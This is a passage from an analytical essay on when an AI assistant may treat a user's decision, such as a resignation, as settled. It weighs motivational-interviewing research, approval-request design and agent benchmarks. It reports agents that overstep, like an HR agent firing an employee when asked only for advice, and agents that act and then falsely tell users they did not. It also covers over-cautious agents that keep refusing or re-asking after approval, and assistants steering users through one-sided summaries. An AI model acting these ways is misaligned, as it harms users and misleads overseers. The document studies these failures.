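Ambivalence still matters as evidence. If Maya was torn an hour ago, a vague remark is less likely to be an instruction, and a clear instruction is more likely to be one she will want to take back. If the assistant helped bring about her decision, it may have treated her unfairly even if she authorized it to send the letter.

### The time between saying and doing

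When a person acts for herself, she is still choosing at the moment she acts. If Maya sends her resignation letter herself on Monday, that is good evidence that she wants to resign on Monday. An assistant that sends it for her on Monday, based on what she wrote the night before, has only the older evidence. If the assistant acts as soon as she writes, the evidence is current, but she has had no time to reconsider.

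MI clients have time between committing and acting, so a weak commitment can lapse before they act on it. When an AI system acts as soon as a user commits, a weak commitment can have the same result as a strong one. This is an inference from how MI works, and no one appears to have tested it directly. The study by Kuerbis and colleagues gives it some support, because drinkers' statements about their commitment in a session poorly predicted how committed they felt on the following days.

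Some invented numbers show how much the interval between deciding and acting could matter. Suppose 100 people end an evening's chat by saying they are going to resign, and a week later 60 would still want to and 40 would not. If they have to write and send their own letters, perhaps 5 of the 40 resign before they change their minds. Perhaps 15 of the 60 also put it off and stay in jobs they want to leave. So 50 people resign, 5 of them mistakenly. If an assistant sends all the letters that night, 100 resign, 40 of them mistakenly.

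The interval is a crude filter, because tedium and nerves can stop good decisions as well as bad ones. An assistant that helped those 15 people leave would benefit them, and some may have turned to it because they had failed to act on their own. But they can still resign the following week, while the 40 people whose letters went out too early would need their employers to agree to take them back.

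## Signs that a decision is settled

The wait between deciding and acting would matter less if an assistant could tell which of those 100 people will still want to resign in a week. To do that, it would have to recognize a settled decision, one that the user treats as closed and would still hold outside the conversation. MI counselors have a similar problem near the end of a session, when they judge whether a client is ready to plan.

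### What MI counselors look for

Trainers teach counselors to watch for six signs. The client voices more change talk and less sustain talk. She shows resolve, perhaps only by seeming calmer and talking less about the problem. She asks how other people have made the change. She describes what life would be like afterward, which MI's founders call envisioning. She also takes small first steps, such as going to one AA meeting.

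A counselor who sees these signs usually gives a summary and then asks a "key question" about what the client thinks she will do. The summary draws together the client's change talk (Miller and Rollnick, 2012, *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms*).

The evidence for these signs is uneven. Less sustain talk has the best support, although its correlation with what clients later do is only about .2. The amount of change talk predicts almost nothing. Researchers know even less about clients' questions, partly because of how they code sessions. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code v. 2.1*, a manual for coders, classifies a client's question as neutral, so a client who asks how people get off pain pills shows a sign of readiness but adds nothing to her change-talk score. The manual has no separate categories for resolve or envisioning, so studies that use it can't show whether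 either sign predicts anything.

Some signs can also come from the counselor's efforts. *MIThinker* (2026) includes a scale that rates how well a counselor "softens" sustain talk, the client's arguments against changing. The top score goes to a counselor who works consistently to reduce its "depth, strength, or momentum." If the client's objections then fade, she may be readier to change, or the counselor may just be good at softening objections.

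*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that play smokers so that developers can test counseling chatbots. Each simulated smoker has a readiness score based on its last ten turns, with a point added for each piece of change talk and subtracted for each piece of sustain talk. When the score reaches three, the smoker becomes willing to discuss next steps. If the chatbot keeps pressing for a commitment before then, the smoker ends the session.

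That penalty for pressing too early is sensible, but the score would be misleading for Maya. Her remarks about her team and her pay would stop counting after ten messages, and a few answers about night shifts would take her past three points.

Counselors use these signs to decide when to start planning with someone who can still back out. An assistant about to send a letter needs signs that distinguish a settled decision from conversational momentum, in which the direction, pace and repetition of an exchange tend to move a user toward agreement. Eight possible signs seem worth considering.

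### Who named the option

If the user named an option before the assistant did, the idea didn't come from the assistant. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) reports a related measurement of how much of clients' change talk was a response to advice, both in professional sessions and with three chatbots. The professionals' clients voiced change talk more than 20 times per session, and it tended to come from their own reflection. Two of the chatbots led with advice more often.

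This signal is weak evidence of how the user came to choose the option. Maya was the one who brought up resigning, but the assistant still steered her by choosing which of her reasons to restate. An option the assistant suggests may also be just what she needed, such as a program that pays nurses to retrain.

The signal may be more useful for noticing options that a user has stopped mentioning. Maya also named part-time work, then stopped mentioning it, though no one had told her it was impossible.

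### Whether she volunteered the commitment

Announcing a decision without being asked can be a sign that the user has settled it. *Eliciting Change Talk*, a textbook chapter for health professionals, describes statements of commitment as usually spontaneous and as a sign that a patient is ready to plan.

Asking a user only once to choose may have little effect on how certain they sound. In the career program that Nepal and colleagues analyzed, people sounded noticeably less certain only when the agent had to ask again. So an assistant should mainly watch for commitments that the user made after first declining to choose.

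An assistant could misjudge in either direction whether a user's decision is settled. If it has spent an hour asking about night shifts, those questions may have strongly influenced the user's "I'm leaving", even if its last message didn't ask for a decision. Another user may avoid a badly worded question, then answer sincerely when the assistant rephrases it.

### What became of her objections

An assistant can list every objection the user has raised and check whether the user has answered or accepted each one, not just stopped mentioning it. Maya's worry about pay would count as answered if she found a course with a stipend or worked out that her savings would last. It would also count if she wrote, "I'll be broke for a year and I'm going anyway," because people can decide while still minding the cost.

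Users can stop raising objections because of a conversation's momentum, without having answered them. This is a good reason to expect answered objections to be a better sign that a decision is settled than dropped ones, though no one appears to have compared the two. The evidence that sustain talk (arguments for not changing) predicts behavior is about its amount, not whether the person answered it.

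The signal fails when the user has answered a worry somewhere the assistant can't see. Maya may have worked out her finances with her sister last spring. The assistant can also make a worry look answered when it may not be. If it tells Maya that she'll make new friends and she doesn't object, her worry about her team looks answered, though she may not believe the reassurance.

### Whether she can argue the other side

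The assistant could ask Maya to make the best case for staying and then ask whether she still wants to leave. If her commitment depended on forgetting about her team, making that case should weaken it. Nenkov and Gollwitzer found that listing pros and cons lowered commitment among undecided people and raised it among those who had decided, so a firm answer after the exercise is better evidence that she has decided than one before it.

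The exercise is better evidence that she has decided than that the decision is her own. If the assistant talked her into resigning an hour ago, she may defend that decision as readily as one she reached alone. An articulate person can also recite objections without weighing them. If the assistant writes the case for staying and asks her to confirm that she has considered it, it learns very little.

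### How she words it

"I will" is better evidence of a decision than "I should." CASAA counts "should" and "ought" as reasons to change, so a coder would probably put Maya's "I guess I should just do it" in the same category as her complaint about night shifts.

Even trained coders can't identify commitment from wording alone, because the coding rules have changed. Version 2.1 of the manual treats "I guess I could" as a weak statement of ability, but in version 2.5, CASAA counts a drinker's "I guess I could drive home another way" as a commitment because he is proposing something realistic that he might do. By that rule, "I guess I could give notice in March" might count as a commitment from Maya when she is only thinking aloud.

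The study of drug users by Amrhein and colleagues suggests that the strength of a commitment matters more than its grammar. But strength is hard to judge, and CASAA made strength ratings optional in version 2.1 because of reliability problems. Some people also say "I guess" habitually, while others sound certain about plans they drop within days. An assistant that knows how a user normally writes could allow for this, but it would also have to allow for people's tendency to sound firmer at the end of a chat.

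### Whether it lasts

The most direct test is to ask the user again after a break, such as a night's sleep. The break gives a commitment that depended on the conversation time to fade, while a settled decision should last.

Some evidence of fading comes from two versions of a chatbot for smokers. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) reports how ready the smokers felt to start quitting, on a scale from 0 to 10. With one version, average readiness rose from 5.2 before the conversation to 5.9 just after it, then fell to 5.5 a week later. With the other, it went from 5.0 to 5.6 to 5.3. About half of the increase had disappeared within a week. The smokers' confidence that they could quit faded less. The changes were small and there was no control group, but the pattern fits what Kuerbis and colleagues found among drinkers.

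"Yesterday you decided to resign. Is that still right?" gives Maya an answer to agree with, while "Where are you with the job question today?" leaves the answer open. A new session is also less of a fresh start if the assistant has stored a note that she wants to leave, because the assistant may pick up where it left off.

One follow-up may not be enough to show that a decision is settled. The woman who changes her mind every evening would give the same answer on Monday and Wednesday. A decision can also last because the person is still missing a fact. Maya might spend a month wanting to resign without learning that her hospital offers part-time work.

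### What she has done about it

Steps outside the chat take effort, and other people can respond to them. Maya might ask human resources about her notice period, apply for a course, or tell her partner. *Manual for the Client Language EAsy Rating (CLEAR) Coding System* (Glynn and Moyers, 2012) gives the example of a client who told their parents over dinner about a plan to quit, which meant explaining the decision to people who weren't part of the counseling session.

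Research on client talk doesn't directly support trusting the steps a user has taken more than what they say, though doing so seems reasonable. The research measured how often clients mentioned steps, and those counts didn't predict what they did later. An assistant may be able to see a step for itself, such as a course application in the user's mailbox, but nobody seems to have tested whether that is more informative than hearing the user mention it.

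People also take many steps to find out what they want. SAMHSA suggests that people who aren't ready to give up alcohol for good try a period of sobriety and see how it goes. Maya might visit a college because she is undecided. A step is weaker evidence that a decision is settled if the assistant proposed it, especially since leading people from small commitments to larger ones is a known persuasion technique. It is almost no evidence if the assistant took the step for her.

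### What she thought beforehand

The last sign is that the decision matches what the user said before the assistant could influence her. The evidence could be an old email, a note to herself, or her first message to the assistant. If Maya had written to a friend in January that she would leave in the summer, the plan couldn't have come from an evening's chat in May.

Conlon and Schwardmann could measure how far a chatbot moved people only because they had recorded which way each person leaned beforehand. Without such a record, an assistant can observe only where the user ended up.

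A mismatch between a user's decision and an earlier message doesn't show that anything went wrong, because people talk through decisions partly to change their minds. A match can also mislead, if the user wrote the earlier message during a bad week. Looking for such evidence may be intrusive too. Maya gave the assistant access to her email, but she might be dismayed to find it reading her letters to friends to check whether she meant what she said.

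### Saying yes to a summary

Suppose the assistant writes, "So you've thought this through and you're ready to leave," and Maya answers, "Yes." Her apparent confirmation is a weak sign that her decision is settled.

Motivational interviewing (MI) counselors make their summaries one-sided on purpose at this stage, and developers give chatbots similar instructions. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt for AI models playing a therapist includes instructions to be selective and highlight change talk (what the client says in favor of changing), without ignoring sustain talk (what the client says against it) so completely that they sound insincere. Even if every item in such a summary is true, a user who agrees with it is agreeing with an account that plays down what she said against changing.

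Agreeing is much easier than objecting, and research on choice blindness suggests that Maya might not notice that the summary is wrong.

The usual coding rules give a client's yes the same label as a statement the client volunteers, even though saying yes involves much less. Glynn and Moyers tell coders to count a client's agreement with the therapist's change talk as change talk. When a client says "uh huh," the coder has to guess whether the client is agreeing or only listening. In one of CASAA's examples, a counselor asks, "Don't you ever wish things were different?" The client says "Yeah," and the coder records a desire to change. These rules are reasonable for researchers who want to know which way a client is leaning. But a system that learned from such labels could treat Maya's "yes" to the assistant's sentence as if she had written the sentence herself.

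A correction would be better evidence. "Mostly, but I still want to ask about part-time" shows that Maya compared the summary with what she thinks. The assistant could also ask her to write the summary herself. SAMHSA similarly advises counselors to have clients write contracts for change in their own words. Maya's assistant instead drafted her resignation letter for her.

### What automated coding can detect

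An assistant that used these signals would need software to find them in a conversation. The best-developed software of this kind labels change talk and sustain talk. Ali built AutoMISC, which uses a language model to split a transcript into statements and label each one.

The program agreed with human coders on 88% of 241 statements by smokers when labelling each one as change talk, sustain talk or neutral. With 17 finer labels, such as desire, need and commitment, it agreed 76% of the time but did much worse on the rarer types. Ali had refined the program's instructions using the same conversations, so the program may do less well on new ones. The human labels are also imperfect. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* reports that the coders of these client statements agreed with one another at a kappa of .67, which is substantial but far from complete agreement.

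A harder test used 133 counseling conversations that other experts had already labeled. The program matched them on 77% of clients' turns, but most of those turns were neutral. According to Ali's figures, the program, the experts or both marked 666 turns as sustain talk, but both marked only 234 of these, about a third. For change talk, the overlap was about half. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the two coding schemes, but agreement was lowest on sustain talk, which is the more informative kind.

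Ali also tested whether the labels predicted a change in smokers' confidence a week later. The program scored each statement from −2, for a commitment to keep smoking, to 2, for a commitment to quit or a step toward quitting. Ali then fitted a line through each conversation's scores to see whether the smoker's motivation seemed to rise. The slope had a correlation with the change in confidence of .28 among 106 users of one chatbot and .20 among 93 users of the other. The second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance, and even the first leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Newer language models would probably label the statements more accurately, but they would still be limited to the information in the smokers' words.

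CASAA tells human coders never to work from a transcript alone, because it loses the speaker's tone and pace. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI models use intonation, pauses and emphasis from recordings. That might help a voice assistant, but Maya was typing. If she had sarcastically written "Great, let's blow up my career," a program might have mistaken it for enthusiasm.

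Coders also have to know in advance which change they are listening for. That is easy in a clinic for smokers. Maya never chose a target, so someone would have to choose "resigning" for her. The label for "maybe both, part-time" would depend on that choice, and it could still be sustain talk, change talk or neutral.

Software is probably better at monitoring the assistant, because counting how often the assistant restated each side or repeated a question doesn't require guessing Maya's state of mind. AI models already labeled decision demands reliably in the analysis of the career program.

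### Keeping track of who said what

Many of the signals depend on details that a summary loses, such as who first mentioned something and what the assistant had just asked. Researchers have needed this information too, so CASAA developed a coding system, MI-SCOPE, that preserves the order of turns and lets them see what led up to each statement.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, proposes something similar for AI sales agents, which have to tell a question about a product from a commitment to buy it. The agent stores each thing it learns about a customer together with the turn that supports it, and notes whether the customer stated it explicitly. If the customer corrects something, the correction replaces the old entry. What the agent doesn't know stays marked as unknown, and a guess about what the customer prefers doesn't become a fact without confirmation.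 Tannenbaum hasn't tested the design, but it would suit Maya's assistant well. Three of its entries might be:

- **Stated by Maya, without being asked:** Night shifts are wearing her out.
- **Stated by Maya, when asked to choose between staying and leaving:** "Maybe both, part-time." The assistant did not follow this up.
- **Inferred by the assistant:** Maya wants to resign. This rests on "I guess I should just do it," which she wrote after the assistant repeated its question. She has not confirmed it.

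The third entry shows clearly how little evidence the assistant has. A stored note that said only "User has decided to resign" would leave that out, and the assistant might rely on the note for weeks.

A record like this can still be wrong, because the model that misread Maya may also write the entries. Keeping her exact words lets her or another system check the entries. When she changes her mind, the assistant should add the new statement and keep the old one, because the fact that she was torn may matter later.

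### Maya and a man who has already decided

| Signal | Maya's evening | Evidence of a settled decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Who named the option | She named resigning, and also part-time work | Very little |
| How the commitment arose | The assistant asked twice | No |
| Earlier objections | Her team and pay dropped out, with no answer to either | No |
| The case against | Nobody asked her to make it | Unknown |
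| Wording | "I guess I should just do it" | No |
| Lasting after a break | There has been no break | Unknown |
| Steps outside the chat | She mentions none | No |
| Views beforehand | Her first messages show that she was torn | No |

Maya may have made up her mind and put it badly, but the assistant has almost no evidence that she has decided. It could resolve both unknowns by asking her to make the case for staying and checking with her the next day.

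Daniel, another invented user, opens a conversation by writing, "I signed with another firm on Friday and I start on March 2. Here's my resignation letter. Please send it to my manager at nine tomorrow." The signed contract is in his mailbox.

Before the assistant wrote anything, Daniel had named the option, volunteered the commitment, worded it firmly and made a sacrifice for it. He has raised no objections for the assistant to answer. The assistant could ask him to argue for staying, but he could reasonably be annoyed by that. Conversational momentum isn't a plausible explanation for his decision, since there has been no conversation. He has also said what he wants the assistant to do and when, which none of the eight signals could have established.

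Suppose instead that Daniel had no new job, had just argued with his manager, and wrote, "I quit. Send this now." He would still have named the option himself, volunteered the commitment and worded it firmly. Those signals can help rule out the assistant's influence, but not a passing mood. Only evidence from outside the chat, such as whether he has a contract for a new job or still wants to quit tomorrow, would distinguish this case from the first.

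### Testing the signals

No one appears to have validated any combination of these signals for deciding when an AI may treat a personal decision as settled. Studies, mostly of drinking and smoking, indirectly support a few of the signals. The case for the others depends on reasoning about how momentum works.

Simulated users can't fill this gap. Zhu and colleagues programmed their simulated smokers to become ready when their score reaches three. A test on such users would show whether the signals match that rule, which may not be how people decide.

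A proper study would recruit people facing a real choice in the next month or two, such as whether to change jobs or move. Before talking to an AI, they would privately record which way they were leaning, how sure they were and what worried them. The researchers would then randomly assign them to a balanced assistant, one that mostly restated reasons on one side, or no assistant. Each assistant would ask half its group for a decision once and the other half repeatedly. Neither assistant could carry anything out, and everyone would learn afterward how their assistant had behaved.

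Coders who didn't know the outcomes would score each conversation on the signals, using rules fixed in advance. Other staff would contact participants a day, a week and a month later and ask an open question about where they stood, without mentioning what they had said in the chat. The researchers would also record what participants did and whether they regretted it.

A test of the signals should first measure how often they are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 people who sound decided still hold the decision a week later. If 48 of them show the signals, along with 8 of the other 40, an assistant that relied on the signals would act for 56 people and be wrong about 8, or one in seven. It would also fail to act for 12 people whose decisions held. The signals would need to work better than asking people how sure they are, or waiting a day and asking again, because both are much easier.

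Comparing the assistants would test whether the signals detect commitments that an assistant produced by favoring one side, which can last a week as easily as any others. If 45 of 100 people were classed as settled on leaving their jobs after talking to an assistant that favored leaving, but only 30 of 100 were after talking to the balanced one, at least 15 of the 45 would have been classed that way because of the one-sided assistant. If the signals worked, the gap would be close to zero.

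The researchers would then have to repeat the test with new participants, other kinds of decisions and newer models. Signals that worked for job changes might fail for medical treatment, where people may be frightened or in pain and have less time to change their minds.

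## When an agent should act, ask or wait

Even with a well-tested set of signals, an assistant would be unsure whether some users' decisions were settled. It could then act, ask the user to confirm, or wait and raise the matter again later. The best choice depends on how likely the decision is to be settled and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a user sounds decided, and the assistant estimates from the signals that there is a probability p that her decision is settled. Five other quantities matter:

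- H, the harm of acting on an unsettled decision
- c, the cost of asking her to confirm, mostly the interruption
- d, the cost of waiting
- e, the chance that a user whose decision is unsettled says yes anyway when the assistant asks now
- e′, the same chance after a delay

If the assistant acts at once, it does harm only when the decision is unsettled, so the expected loss is (1 − p)H. Asking imposes a loss of c on every user and still leads to harm when an unsettled user says yes, so the expected loss is c + (1 − p)eH. Similarly, the expected loss from waiting is d + (1 − p)e′H.

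The table uses p = .8, c = 1, d = 20, e = .5 and e′ = .1.

| Harm of acting on an unsettled decision (H) | Act | Ask | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 20.1 | Act |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 21 | Ask |
| 1,000 | 200 | 101 | 40 | Wait |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured such quantities for an AI assistant, and other values would be easy to defend. With these values, acting is best when H is below 10, asking is best from 10 to about 238, and waiting is best above that. A restaurant booking might fall in the lowest range and a resignation in the highest.

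The result depends heavily on e, the share of unsettled users who would say yes if asked. If H is 1,000 and nine in ten would say yes, asking has an expected loss of 181, little better than acting without asking. If only one in five would, the expected loss is 41, almost as good as waiting. So a question that makes it easy to say no can provide much of the benefit of a delay.

A deadline can also change which option is best. If Maya would lose her place on a course by waiting, d might be 200 instead of 20. The total loss from waiting would then be 220, and asking would be the best of the three options.

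The formulas assume that settled users always confirm and that a user who says no suffers no further harm. They also can't make an action permissible. The assistant may send Maya's letter without asking only if she has already authorized it to, however little harm sending the letter seems likely to do.

### What to put in an approval request

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that developers train and test agents in ways that reward going ahead, even when an agent lacks information or permission. It cites a failure documented by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which someone asked an HR agent only for advice on managing an underperforming employee and the agent fired the employee.

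They recommend a "commitment pause" before any action that would create a real commitment the user hasn't clearly approved. The agent prepares the action, tells the user specifically what will happen and what will be different afterward, and goes ahead only if she clearly approves. A vague "Are you sure?" doesn't count, because the user can't tell what she is agreeing to. If the agent asked Maya "Shall I go ahead?", she might think it meant looking into part-time work. "This will email your resignation to Dana, with June 30 as your last day" would be much less likely to confuse her.

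The research on how conversations shape commitments suggests two more rules. First, the request shouldn't contain praise. The career agent that Nepal and colleagues studied often praised an option while asking people to choose. "That's a brave decision! Ready to send it?" would make it awkward for Maya to say no. Second, declining should be as easy as accepting. She should be able to leave the letter unsent without giving a reason, and the assistant shouldn't ask again a minute later. Both rules are meant to lower e, but nobody seems to have tested how much they lower it for decisions like hers.

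An agent can also ask too often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven AI models through 144 simulated tasks in HR and server management. In 120 of them, the agent lacked something it needed before acting. In the other 24, the user had already given explicit approval, so the agent should have gone ahead. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o completed 19 of those 24 tasks. When instructed to avoid guessing and make sure the user wanted to proceed, it completed only one. Some models kept asking for confirmation no matter how clearly the user had already given it.

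The researchers then added a separate program that checked each action before the agent could carry it out, partly by using a second model to judge whether the user had approved it. With this check, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 approved tasks and stopped or paused in 90% of the risky ones, up from 53% with no safety instructions. But the researchers also told the agents in this condition not to ask again once a user had said yes, and that instruction may explain much of the recovery.

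Under one proposal, the company deploying an agent decides in advance which tools need approval, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the user's wording. This works well for a tool that pays bonuses but less well for email, because a rule strict enough to require approval for Maya's resignation email would also require it when she sends a colleague a recipe.

### When people stop reading the questions

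Every minor request can make the user less attentive to the next, so a trivial question is a greater burden than the second it takes to answer. The comparison leaves out this effect because it covers each question separately.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents relied heavily on users' approvals, which creates a high risk that people will start ignoring warnings or granting too much permission. Often the only alternative was to let another AI model review the actions, with little or no user control.

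*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn off approval requests altogether because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Uninformative requests contributed to the problem in 31 reports. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorizes whatever code is in that file. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

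Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If Maya has approved 30 calendar changes this week, her assistant can't infer from those approvals whether she wants it to submit her resignation.

People approve things they didn't ask for even in a short session, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action approved those seven 40% of the time, even though the approval requests described each action in plain language and didn't recommend it.

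The 34 participants were selective. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Still, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The study took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake, so it can't show what happens after months of requests. It does suggest that some people will approve an action they never asked for, even when the question is clear.

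An assistant could ask less often by having the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) lists this among the ways developers already try to reduce fatigue. Approving a whole plan works for a trip, where the steps serve one purpose, but not for a plan that combines Maya's resignation with other big decisions. Her assistant should group routine steps for approval and ask separately about anything she couldn't undo.

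### Whether agents hold back when they should

All this assumes that an agent can recognize when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each pair, the agent had everything it needed and was expected to act. The other version changed one detail to give the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as an instruction that didn't specify which patient's record to send, or a necessary tool that kept failing.

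An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. For tasks that changed something, Liu and colleagues checked both what the agent did and what it told the user. An agent failed if it sent an email while expressing doubts about sending it.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got just over 59% of the pairs right. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59% of those where they should not. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only asked for a report, as if H made no difference.

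In one of the eight kinds of problem, as in Maya's case, the action is high-stakes and there is no sign that the user has considered the consequences. The best model got 53% of those pairs right, and the worst got 7%. In 2.6% of all the tasks where agents should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user that it hadn't. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

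Telling agents to be careful helped some but not others. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check every request and refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40% to 63% of pairs right, but Claude Opus 4.7, which was already fairly cautious, fell from 59% to 51%. Claude held back in 93% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79%, but it also wrongly held back much more often in the others. The instruction made it stop more readily without making it noticeably better at distinguishing the two kinds of task. An assistant like that would protect Maya, but it would also annoy users who had really decided.

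Developers have released stronger models since the study, and successive Claude and Gemini models had already become better at holding back. But ability alone may not be enough, because a model that could do a task was no more likely to hold back when it should. Each task also consisted of a single instruction, so none involved an assistant that had to account for its own effect on the user after an evening of conversation.

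The standard is debatable in high-stakes cases. Liu and colleagues give the example "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel." An agent that simply does so fails, even though the user explicitly asked for it. Asking once seems reasonable, but a user with good reasons might find even that presumptuous.

### Cooling-off periods in law

Lawmakers have long dealt with people who agree to things too quickly. In the EU, someone who buys online, by phone or from a seller at the door can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. Legislators created this right because online buyers can't inspect what they are getting, and because people who buy from a visiting seller may be caught by surprise or feel under pressure.

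The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule is narrower. It gives buyers until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel certain sales made in their homes or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. It doesn't cover purchases made entirely online. The commission adopted the rule in the 1970s after complaints about high-pressure door-to-door selling.

How often people use these rights seems to vary widely. Online shoppers in Europe often return clothes. But American sellers told the law professor Jeff Sovern, in a survey for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), that few buyers canceled. Perhaps most of those buyers were content. Others may have forgotten the right, felt embarrassed, or found it easier to keep the purchase than to write to the seller.

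These laws let the sale go through and allow the buyer to reverse it. An assistant can do the same only when the action is reversible. Maya's hospital may not let her take back a resignation, so any delay has to come before the letter goes out. Even the EU right has exceptions, such as contracts to transport goods on a fixed date, which would probably include hiring movers for a particular Saturday.

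Waiting periods for handguns are closer to what Maya's assistant would need, because the buyer doesn't receive the gun until the delay is over. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared US states over several decades and estimated that such laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%. It also found fewer gun suicides. The comparison is observational, and killing someone is very different from changing jobs, but the study is some evidence that an intention can pass when people have to wait before acting on it.

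Sovern's survey also bears on what an assistant should do when the delay ends. In the morning, the assistant could send Maya's letter unless she objects, or only if she says yes again. If people often fail to cancel things they don't want, her silence would be poor evidence that she still wants to resign. For a resignation, the assistant should get a new yes before sending the letter.

### What AI developers have written

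OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, and these cover steering users as well as taking actions. In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. Maya's assistant emphasized one side all evening, but it had no evident agenda, so it isn't clear that it broke this rule.

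Anthropic uses a different test in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test fits Maya's case better because it doesn't depend on the assistant having an agenda. But a model can apply the test only to influence it has noticed.

OpenAI wants its models to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to ask for clarification when a wrong assumption would do too much harm. Anthropic tells Claude to look for ways to keep working without constant interruptions, but says that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. Both positions come close to weighing the harm of a wrong action against the delay of asking. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions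 about their own lives, including decisions it wouldn't make.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft in September 2026, focuses more on control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027 onward. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that principle, if Maya had told her assistant never to email her manager without her approval, the assistant would have to leave the letter unsent even if it thought she wanted it sent.

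### The case against making people wait

Someone could accept the cost comparison and still think that an assistant has no right to slow Maya down. Adults are entitled to act on impulse. A nurse may quit at the end of a terrible shift without having to prove that she thought about it first. People marry, emigrate and leave jobs while full of doubt, and some remain glad that they didn't stop to think. A secretary who held back his employer's letters until she seemed calmer would soon be fired, and most people would think he deserved it.

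Delay also harms users who have already decided. Suppose 100 users sound decided, with the numbers used earlier and an H of 1,000. Eighty are settled and 20 are not. If the assistant asks all of them immediately, 10 of the 20 say yes and act on an unsettled decision. If it waits, two do. Waiting therefore spares eight people but delays all 100, including the 80 settled users, who gain nothing from it.

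Waiting harms some users far more than average. A woman who has finally found the courage to leave a violent partner may lose it overnight. Her decision was right, but if she no longer wants to leave in the morning, the assistant would conclude that it had never been settled and that waiting had saved her from a mistake. A rule that a decision has to last until the next day favors inaction, because people who are tired and frightened often do nothing.

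Second-guessing a user is also a way of influencing her. When an assistant asks "Are you sure?", the user may reasonably infer that it thinks she is wrong. If it asks Maya to sleep on resigning but would never ask her to sleep on staying, it pushes her toward staying. The assistant also has to estimate H, so its views about careers and risk would help determine who has to wait. And after steering her in one direction all evening, it is poorly placed to protect her from her own judgment.

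A reluctant assistant would also burden some users more than others. Most people can send the email themselves, but someone who relies on the assistant because of a disability, or because writing to her manager terrifies her, may not find that easy.

### What the objection rules out

Much of this is right, and it limits what an assistant may do. But it applies fully only when the user has given a clear instruction, and Maya hasn't. Asking whether she wants the letter sent doesn't override her wishes, because the assistant doesn't yet know what they are. The secretary shouldn't hold back a letter his employer told him to mail. But a good secretary wouldn't mail one just because his employer sighed and said she supposed she should quit, and he would speak up first if he had talked her into writing it.

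When the instruction is clear, the assistant can use the formula to decide what to offer, but not to justify refusing. It can offer once to hold the letter until morning. If the user says no, it should send the letter, even if the formula favors waiting. People in serious danger, such as the man who wants to stop taking insulin, are an exception. Leaving a steady job isn't dangerous in that sense.

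To avoid steering people toward staying, the assistant should treat decisions to stay and decisions to leave alike. If it offers to hold a resignation overnight, it should make the same offer when someone wants to turn down a job or withdraw an application late at night. Where waiting would be dangerous, as it may be for the woman leaving a violent partner, the assistant should act as soon as she tells it to and help her get somewhere safe.

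The assistant could also let users decide in advance when they want to wait. Maya might write one calm Sunday, "Hold any message about quitting my job until nine the next morning, then ask me again." She would be the one choosing the delay and judging how serious a resignation is. Rules like this can also speed things up. The woman with the violent partner could tell the assistant beforehand to book her a room the moment she asks, without questioning it.

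In practice, such rules might mostly postpone decisions, as they did in Yan's study. Before the simulated day began, 35 other participants each wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they could choose "allow," "ask" or "never." They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

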